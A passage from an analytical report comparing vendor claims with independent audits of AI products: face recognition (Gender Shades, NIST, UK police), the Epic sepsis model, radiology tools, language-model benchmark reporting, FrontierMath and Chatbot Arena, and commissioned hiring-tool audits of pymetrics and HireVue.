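The researchers sent the paper to the three vendors in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. In August 2018, for *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three vendors' new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face-recognition company, neither of which the original study had named. The gap below is the error rate for darker women minus the error rate for lighter men, in percentage points.

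| Product | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, for the three named companies, so none of them had to make its product worse for lighter-skinned men to improve it for darker-skinned women.

The timing suggests that being named in the study may have prompted the companies to improve their products, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows whether they had been improving as well. The researchers also had specific reasons for choosing those two: Kairos had spoken publicly about the study, and Amazon was promoting its software to police. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that a vendor could have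 rebuilt the face set from the published description and tuned its product to those faces. Testing the products on a second set of faces with a similar mix would have shown whether any vendor had done this.

The updates are also the closest this work comes to evidence about training data. IBM and Microsoft both suggested that more varied data had helped, which would mean the old data was probably part of the problem. But neither company revealed exactly what the new datasets contained, or how much of the improvement came from other changes to the software.

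### Amazon's objections

Amazon's product, Rekognition, had the worst result, and some US police were already using it. Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud business, replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Labelling a face as male or female is facial analysis, while police use facial recognition, which compares faces to find ones that belong to the same person. Wood wrote that the two differ in technology and training data. The technology-policy think tank ITIF complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that nearly all the news coverage had confused the two.

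WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* quotes Buolamwini's reply that a company with one biased face product is unlikely to have made its others free of bias. That is a good reason to test the other products, but it doesn't establish that they are biased. Wood was right that the error rate for labeling faces male or female doesn't measure how often Rekognition matches the wrong person.

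Wood's objection about confidence scores is weaker. Rekognition gives a confidence score with each answer, and Amazon told police to use only matches scored at 99% or more. The researchers had accepted each product's top label, however low its score. Counting only high-confidence answers can change the results a lot. When IBM repeated the Gender Shades test on its new version and counted only answers above 99% confidence, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. But a face that a product can't label with confidence is still a failure for anyone relying on the label, and in the 2017 test IBM's confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women. A fair report would give the share of faces discarded in each group alongside the error rate on the rest.

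Customers don't necessarily follow the recommended setting either. A spokesperson for one sheriff's office that used Rekognition said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

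Wood also wrote that the researchers had tested an outdated version, since Amazon had made large improvements in November 2018. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new version. Amazon's test of that version covered 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it labelled sex. A test of that size would be very unlikely to miss a gap of 31 points. The new version may have been far better, Amazon's images may have been easier, or the confidence threshold may have removed the hard cases, but Amazon did not publish enough to tell which. Other researchers objected in an open letter, reported by DevClass, that ethnicity is no substitute for skin type in such a test.

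### NIST's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition itself, on a far larger scale. Developers submit software, NIST runs it on photographs they never see, and NIST publishes its method and the results, naming the developers. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, describes the tests as free, black-box and open to developers from any country, but not a certification. In 2019 Amazon said that Rekognition could not be "downloaded" for testing outside Amazon's cloud, so tests that rely on vendors to submit software may leave out an important product.

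NIST keeps its photographs secret, so vendors can't tune their software to them, as they could with the Gender Shades set. The secrecy also means that outsiders have to rely on NIST's description of what the photographs contain.

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Systems normally use one threshold for everybody, so if pairs of strangers from one group tend to score higher than pairs from another, the first group will have more false positives at any threshold.

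How much an error matters depends on the use. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again. When police search a database, a false positive puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny, as NIST pointed out in announcing its 2019 study of demographic differences. That study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The rates were often highest for African American women. Wood was right to distinguish analysis from recognition, but most of the industry had a problem with recognition too.

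The software has since become much more accurate. Grother said in June 2026 that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database and the photographs are reasonably good and not too far apart in time, but he still listed demographics among the caveats. He showed that, at the same threshold, one current algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 born in Eastern Europe, 1 in 3,700 for South Asia and 1 in 1,550 for West Africa.

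The gaps are larger in database searches, and they vary greatly between vendors. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of algorithms that search for people in a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. The test measures the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. Its examples include a rate for East Asian women about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and a rate for West African women about 19 times that for Eastern European women. They also include an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

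These ratios depend partly on who is in the database. It held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, and a bigger group offers more chances of a false match. If women are falsely matched only with women of their own group, and all pairs within a group are equally likely to match, then adjusting for group size lowers the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50. This correction is rough, but it shows why a police force with a different database shouldn't expect the same ratios.

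The test also uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, because NIST has no more detailed records. To improve the match, NIST chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about, for example, Black Americans or British Asians.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend heavily on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose a dark-skinned face, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. False positives occur even when both photographs are perfect, and the page lists under-representation in the training data as one possible reason. NIST can't confirm this for any given vendor because it receives the finished software without the training data. The large differences between algorithms on the same photographs suggest that developers can reduce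 the gaps between demographic groups.

### Police face recognition in Britain

A vendor may send NIST a prototype that differs from the product a police force later buys, and the force will use that product with its own cameras and settings. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They contracted the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test it in operational conditions. The National Physical Laboratory's study (2023) tested NeoFace, software from the Japanese company NEC, and followed international standards for biometric testing. It covered live cameras, searches with stored images, and checks that an officer starts on the spot.

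The results for live cameras depended on the threshold. ID Tech reports the results at higher thresholds, and Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports those at lower ones.

| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | No false positives |
| 0.62 | One false positive |
| 0.60 (default) | Lower recognition rate for Black women, not statistically significant |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More false positives, with a statistically significant imbalance against Black people |

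The result supports the conclusion that the Metropolitan Police's default threshold of 0.60 was a much safer choice than 0.56. It doesn't support ID Tech's conclusion that the higher thresholds completely eliminate the possibility of demographic bias. The test produced no false positives at those thresholds, so it can't show whether the few that would turn up in a much longer trial would be spread evenly across demographic groups. A higher threshold also means missing more of the people the police are looking for.

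Much worse figures came out in December 2025 for a different system, which compares a photograph of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The laboratory had tested it for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. According to press reports in the AI Incident Database, at a lower setting the false positive identification rate (the share of searches for people not in the database that return a wrong candidate) was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, and it was particularly high for Black women.

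An error rate at one setting isn't enough to tell what happened to anyone, because that depends on the setting the police used, how many of their searches were for people with no custody photograph, and how carefully officers checked the candidates. The choice of setting was also contentious. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully pressed to keep using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. If that's right, the gap in practice came from the forces' decision as well as from the algorithm.

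According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that independent testers had found to have "no statistically significant bias", and would test it early in 2026. The strength of that result depends on how many searches the testers ran. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, stressed that the findings of bias applied only to the old algorithm, not to other systems on trial. It also said that police had apparently used the technology without adequate safeguards.

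The laboratory has no stake in selling face recognition, but the Home Office commissioned the test and had the results before others did. The deputy head of the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Buyers can also have reasons to keep a bad result quiet, so an auditor may need to be independent of both the vendor and the buyer.

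A standing laboratory can test the next product in the same way as the last. Science and Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* describes a later test of a rival system using the method and dataset from 2023, so police can compare the two systems directly.

### Changing only the name

Tests of hiring tools usually lack the clear right answer that face tests have, because nobody knows for certain who deserved an interview. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, it may be treating them differently, or the men who applied may have had more relevant experience. The impact ratio, which New York City's hiring audit law relies on, can't distinguish between these explanations.

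In paired testing, the tester submits the same application twice and changes only a marker of group membership, usually the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study with fictitious résumés followed the same logic, but software is easier to test this way because an employer would notice two identical CVs under different names, while a language model that scores each CV in a fresh session has no record of the other one.

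Suppose a tester sends a CV-screening tool 1,000 CVs, each once under a typically white name and once under a typically Black name. The tool selects both versions of 290 CVs, neither version of 670, only the white-named version of 30, and only the Black-named version of 10. The selection rates are therefore 32% for white names and 30% for Black names. If the name made no difference, the 40 CVs with only one version selected should divide about evenly between the two groups, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 450 tests.

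Pairing also greatly reduces the data needed. The margin of error on this gap is about 1.2 points. With 1,000 white applicants and a separate 1,000 Black applicants, it would be about 4 points, too wide to tell a 2-point gap from chance.

Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some matched pairs get different results by chance. These differences should favour each group equally often, which makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. Running each version several times averages them out. It's harder to know what a name conveys, because it can suggest age, class or religion as well as race. Testers need many names per group to avoid measuring the effect of a few unusual ones. They also need to test the instructions and job descriptions that employers use, because names may affect a model's answers under some instructions but not others.

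A test can also find no difference when a system is biased. The hiring model that Amazon abandoned gave lower scores to applicants who mentioned activities associated with women, such as coaching a women's football league. If two CVs had both mentioned the league and differed only in the first name, both would have lost marks, so the test would have shown no difference. To find the bias, the tester would have had to think of varying the activity instead.

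With some products, a tester cannot change one trait, such as race, and keep everything else the same. Aon's gridChallenge, for example, scores how a person plays a game. To test a tool like that, an outside auditor has to recruit real people from each group, compare their scores, and work out how much of any gap reflects ability to do the job.

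## Vendor results compared with outside results

Amazon and its critics never settled how well Rekognition worked, partly because they tested different versions on different photographs. A vendor's figure is easier to check when an outsider can run the same product on cases with known outcomes. Hospitals can do this because they keep records of what happened to each patient, and several have used them to test a commercial model that predicts sepsis.

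### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-record software covers more than half of US patients, released a model to warn staff about sepsis. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that calculates a risk score by adding up weighted facts from a patient's record, and it updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

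Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They studied 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the hospital's alert threshold was within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It detected 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. There were about seven false alarms for every correct one.

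An alert helps most when staff haven't noticed the sepsis. The researchers found 183 cases in which the model raised an alert and the patient had not received antibiotics in time. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed. This figure understates the model's performance, because the 183 cases are 7% of all sepsis cases, including those that clinicians caught.

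Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It also said that they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it. Epic's best point was that the model would probably have found those 183 patients if the hospital had used it in real time, though staff would have had to deal with 38 alerts for each of them.

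The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and Michigan measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis.

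University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports on a later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of doctors' suspicions, such as tests and treatments. The 0.87 is better than Epic's own result, but it includes scores from after doctors had ordered the test, when a warning is of little use to them.

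### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, a more flexible method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, though the outside researchers who quote these figures cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff.

Two of those researchers, Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, had also worked on the 2021 study and were critics of the previous version. Their team's paper, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and supported Epic's figures. The AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 in Oregon, 0.90 at Emory in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team counted only scores from before the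 first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

All four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients, so the result doesn't show how the standard version performs. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients whose sepsis began in that time. This removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. False alarms also remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

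The old model ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. So it did as well in at least one place as Epic originally reported (0.76 to 0.83), and some of Michigan's poor result in 2021 may have come from its mix of patients. Large referral hospitals treat more complicated cases, and the new model also did worse at the two sites made up only of such hospitals.

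In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version of the new model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86, the top of Epic's range. When they instead checked at every hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62.

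The first method overstates the model's accuracy in two ways. It discards false alarms that patients with sepsis set off more than eight hours before onset. It also gives the model little time to raise a false alarm for patients without sepsis, who typically left within five hours, while the typical patient with sepsis stayed nearly a week. The researchers then simulated the common hospital practice of muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, which meant that an early false alarm could mute a later correct alert. The AUC fell to 0.53.

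| Version | Who measured it | Which scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Up to the clinician's intervention | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2021 | Before the clinician's intervention | 0.63 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2024 | Whole stay | 0.87 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2024 | Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2024 | Before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, four systems | Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.65–0.84 |
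| 2 | Epic, three sites | Not published | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues, four systems | Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | Highest score per stay | 0.86 |
| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | Every hour | 0.62 |

The hourly figure is a better guide to how many useful warnings a hospital will get, though retraining the model on local patients would probably improve that figure.

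### How much a new hospital lowers the score

Medical AI models usually do worse on patients from new places, even when nobody has exaggerated the original results. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Of the 86 algorithms studied, more than 80% did worse on external data and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* gives the meaning of "substantially" as a drop of more than 10%. If the change of data made no difference, about half of the algorithms should have done slightly better and half slightly worse.

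*Radiology artificial intelligence*, another systematic review, describes similar results more reassuringly. In the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, performance fell by 6% on average. It fell by 10% or less in 78% of them and by more than that in the remaining 22%, close to the 24% in the other review. The largest fall was 44%. A buyer can therefore expect a modest drop from most products but can't tell beforehand which ones will perform much worse.

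More recent studies also found mostly small drops. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six of them, including one of a commercial tool for finding prostate cancer, whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Another tool, for finding multiple sclerosis lesions, scored 0.95 on internal data and 0.93 on external data after its developers added computer-generated images to its training data. Without those images, it scored 0.84 on external data, so more varied training data may prevent much of the drop.

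These reviews compare results across datasets rather than across testers, and the team that built an algorithm may also have run its external test. They give a rough idea of how large a gap to expect from new patients alone. Epic's model performed 17% to 24% worse in Michigan's test than the vendor had reported, compared with an average drop of 6% in the reviews. That supports the explanation that the definition and timing of sepsis also mattered, although a sepsis model may not behave like an image classifier.

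### How much outside evidence exists

Few medical products have had as much outside attention as Epic's. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe by March 2023. They found at least one study for 66% of the products, compared with 36% of the 100 products in a similar survey from 2020. European rules require vendors to have clinical evidence for certification but don't require them to publish it.

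The share of studies independent of the vendor did not grow. Antonissen and colleagues checked each study's authors, funding and declared interests, and counted 116 of 237 studies (49%) as independent in the 2020 survey and 188 of 421 newer ones (45%), a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the newer studies measured technical performance or accuracy, and about a quarter examined whether a product changed doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs.

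Digital pathology, where software analyses images of tissue samples, has much less independent evidence. In *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, Matthews, McGenity and colleagues (2024) found 26 products approved for sale in Europe or Britain. Eleven of them (42%) had a peer-reviewed study on external data. Only four of the 23 publications about the 26 products had neither a vendor author nor vendor funding. Manufacturers had certified 24 of the products themselves, under older rules that put such software in the lowest risk class.

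Neither survey compares the accuracy reported in vendor-funded and independent studies, so neither shows that funding inflated any result. Vendors have a legitimate reason to pay for such studies, since hospitals may not have the money or staff to run them. But a doctor choosing a pathology product will often have only the vendor's claims to rely on, and can't know whether an unfavourable study went unpublished.

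### Scores for language models

Developers of language models usually report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Others should be able to repeat these tests easily, because many benchmarks are public and anyone can pay to use the models. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered published scores into one database to see how often others do repeat them. By June 2026 the database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

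For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, and that party was often an outsider. On MMLU-Pro, a popular test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had only third-party results, 6 had only the developer's and 12 had both. The share with results from only the developer was highest, at 15.1%, for agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out multi-step tasks, and lowest, at 0.8%, for safety benchmarks.

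Reuel and colleagues also checked whether each result was reported with the basic settings needed to repeat it. For most benchmarks, these were only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of results. For 180 combinations with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers reported on average 0.0% of these settings and outsiders reported 16.6%.

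This is good evidence that outsiders document their tests slightly better, though they still left out five of every six settings. It doesn't show that their scores are more accurate. The comparison also covers only what someone entered in the database. If a developer described its settings in a footnote to a long report and nobody copied them over, the entry would be blank.

Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement. About 900 combinations had results from more than one party, and in 7.2% of these at least one score differed by more than 5%. Among the 181 groups of scores in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, the rate was 51.9% (94 groups). The first rate is probably so low because many of the 900 combinations had no matching scores to compare. The second is more relevant to how often two organisations agree when they measure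 the same thing.

Even the 51.9% may be too high. Organisations use different names for the same model or test, so software has to match them up. In a manual check of samples, the software was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of measures. A wrong match can make two different tests look like one test with conflicting results. In one example from the paper, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. Llama 3.2 comes in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and a gap of 41 points could easily mean that they tested different sizes.

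The 5% threshold also ignores chance. On a benchmark with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points.

Outside evaluators also disagree with each other. Both organisations in the Llama example were outsiders, as were the two that reported scores of 84.7% and 98.9% for GPT-5 on the same set of maths problems. A gap between a developer's score and one outsider's is therefore weak evidence that the developer exaggerated.

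The database is also incomplete, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. They list FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, as one for which only the developer had reported a GPT-5 score. But Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, had published its own GPT-5 score in August 2025.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath had already been the subject of a dispute. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 as a collection of original problems, which it kept private so that models couldn't learn the answers from the internet. At the time, no model had solved more than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25%.

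The same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, but it said it should have been more open with the mathematicians. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch AI was preparing another set whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

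When OpenAI released o3 publicly in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and scored it at about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because OpenAI used better supporting software, gave the model more computing time, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the newer set of 290. If OpenAI used the earlier set, its model solved about 45 of 180 problems, while the public o3 solved about 29 of 290 in Epoch AI's test. If the two sets were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap that wide far less than once in a thousand tries.

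OpenAI said that it had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, so it was different from the model tested in December. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, alongside the 25% achieved with a great deal of computing time. These explanations are enough to account for the gap, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Still, because OpenAI had access to the solutions, outsiders had to trust a verbal promise. Customers who had seen the 25% score also bought a model that scored 10%.

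### Picking the best of many tries

A developer can also get a misleadingly high score from a sound test by running it many times and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site used the votes to rank models, and developers advertised their rankings. Some developers could test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

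If all 27 versions were equally good, and chance in the voting varied their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the versions' true level on average. On the site's scale, a lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes, which can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

LMArena, which ran the site, replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in 2024, that all developers could test privately, and that several of the paper's figures were wrong. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed in the ranking, so they also had an interest in the results. Luck in the voting also matters less over time, because votes cast after release move the score back towards its true level.

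However, new votes on LMArena don't remove the advantage of choosing a version that suits the site's voters. Meta advertised that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which it had adapted for conversation, ranked second, but the version it released to the public ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its policy and said Meta should have made clear that it had submitted a customised model.

Private test questions make it harder for developers to tailor a model to the test, but may not make the scores more useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents played developers, funders and regulators. In the simulation, keeping the questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test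 because they chose many features of the market themselves.

### When a gap counts against the vendor

The vendor's best defence is that outsiders often don't know how to use the product well. An outsider may set the wrong threshold, skip the retraining that a hospital would do, or give a language model too little time or poor instructions. Once hospitals had set it up as intended, Epic's second version performed as well as the company had said. A language model's developer may be the only one who knows which settings bring out its full ability.

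This defence works only if customers can get the same setup. A hospital that can't retrain a model should rely on results for the standard version, and someone who buys o3 should rely on results for the model on sale. The defence also assumes that a high score makes the developer look good. When a test measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the developer may prefer a low score, and will get one if it puts too little effort into the test.

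When a vendor's figure differs from an outsider's, each side can look for the reason by applying its own method to the other's data. Suppose a vendor reports an AUC of 0.90 for a pneumonia model, counting every score from its own hospitals, and an outsider elsewhere gets 0.70, counting only scores from before treatment. The vendor would then count every score in the outsider's data, and the outsider would count only the pre-treatment scores in the vendor's.

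| | Vendor's hospitals | Outsider's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Scores before treatment only | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Moving to the outsider's hospital lowers the result by 0.04 whichever scores they count, and leaving out the later scores lowers it by 0.16 at either hospital. So most of the gap comes from the method, and the vendor and the outsider can debate which method suits doctors. Real results won't usually divide this neatly, because a method may matter more at one hospital than at another.

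For a fair comparison, the vendor and the outside tester need to use the same version of the product and record the settings and the date. They should agree on what counts as a correct answer before they see the results. For a language model, they should also use the same questions, tools and computing budget, and run the test several times to see how much the score varies by chance. If the vendor thinks the outside tester's setup is poor, it can supply its own for the tester to run.

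Selective reporting is harder to rule out, because it depends on results that nobody outside the company has seen. A single outside test can show that a vendor's score is too high for the product on sale, but not how many versions the vendor tried or whether it left out hospitals where the model did badly. To rule it out, the vendor would have to register its plan before testing and then report every run. In June 2026, none of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' database had a link to such a plan.

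## Commissioned audits with inside access: who sets the terms

If a company grants inside access, an auditor can see which results it left out, what its code does and whether its staff act on warnings, none of which is visible to an outsider testing the finished product. Companies usually want something in return, such as a say over the questions, time to fix problems before they become public, or the right to remove passages from the report. A few auditors have published enough about their terms to show what each side gave up.

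### pymetrics opens its code

pymetrics sold employers a set of online games for screening applicants. For each job it trained a model on how the employer's current staff played, and it recommended applicants who played like them. The company said that it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before release and retrained any that failed. In 2020 it paid researchers at Northeastern University to find out whether this was true.

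Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, set out to check whether pymetrics' source code calculated impact ratios as the company's documents described, and whether its models used race or sex as an input. They also examined whether an employer could get a biased model past the company's checks by supplying bad data, whether a careless pymetrics employee could let one through, and whether the company's data cleaning distorted the results.

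pymetrics gave the researchers internal manuals, its source code and eight "notebooks", the working documents in which its data scientists build a model and record the results. Seven notebooks came from real projects for clients, and one of those came with its training and test data. The researchers didn't tell the company which tests they planned, even when they needed help running the code. At the end they watched a data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the notebooks matched normal practice.

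The sample was the weak point because pymetrics itself picked five of the notebooks, at random, from the previous six months of projects. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith. To rule out hand-picking, an auditor would ask for a list of every project and draw the sample independently.

The researchers knew that taking the company's money would raise doubts about their objectivity, but they worried that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people with other funding could do them, and graduate students might end up working for free. They compromised on a grant to the university, which pymetrics paid in full before it saw any findings. The contract kept the code, data and manuals confidential and gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before the researchers discussed it in public. The researchers kept final control of the text. In *Algorithm Audits*,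 Wilson has published the contract, the budget, the final report with one technical section redacted, and a promise not to work for any of pymetrics' competitors.

These are good terms, and the audit found things that nobody could have learned from outside. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, the models didn't use race or sex as inputs, and the researchers couldn't get a biased model past the checks by tampering with an employer's data. But nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without running the test. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the researchers thought this was reasonable.

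The arrangement narrowed the audit's scope. Before starting, the researchers agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of groups, such as Black men. They didn't examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job. They also left out the yearly checks that pymetrics ran on models already in use, which turned out to be an important omission.

The pymetrics applications that Bommasani and Bana analysed date from December 2018 to December 2022, a period that includes the audit. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black candidates and 58.3% of white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested positions individually, 136 of the 772 with enough data (17.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants. Correcting for the number of tests lowers this to about one in ten.

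Wilson and colleagues may still have been right about the code. pymetrics tested each new model on past players whose race it knew, and the people who then applied for a particular job may have played differently. An auditor who reads the code learns that the company runs its test, but not how well the test predicts what happens to applicants. Bommasani and Bana could study this because they chose their own questions, under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

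### HireVue's press release

In its audit of HireVue, ORCAA read documents, tried the platform as a candidate would and interviewed stakeholders, but didn't audit the code, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). ORCAA (2021) describes how it collected stakeholders' concerns, chose the most important ones and listed tasks for HireVue to address each. Interviews can reveal concerns that nobody would find in code, but they can't confirm that the code does what the documents describe.

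ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted this in a January 2021 press release. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) reports that the audit covered only a test for early-career candidates, and that critics widely accused HireVue of using it as a publicity stunt. HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report publicly available. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see it.

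HR Brew points out that ORCAA had stated that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". The limit was in the report, but someone who saw only the press release could easily miss it. "As advertised" is also a weak standard, because it depends on what the company chose to advertise.

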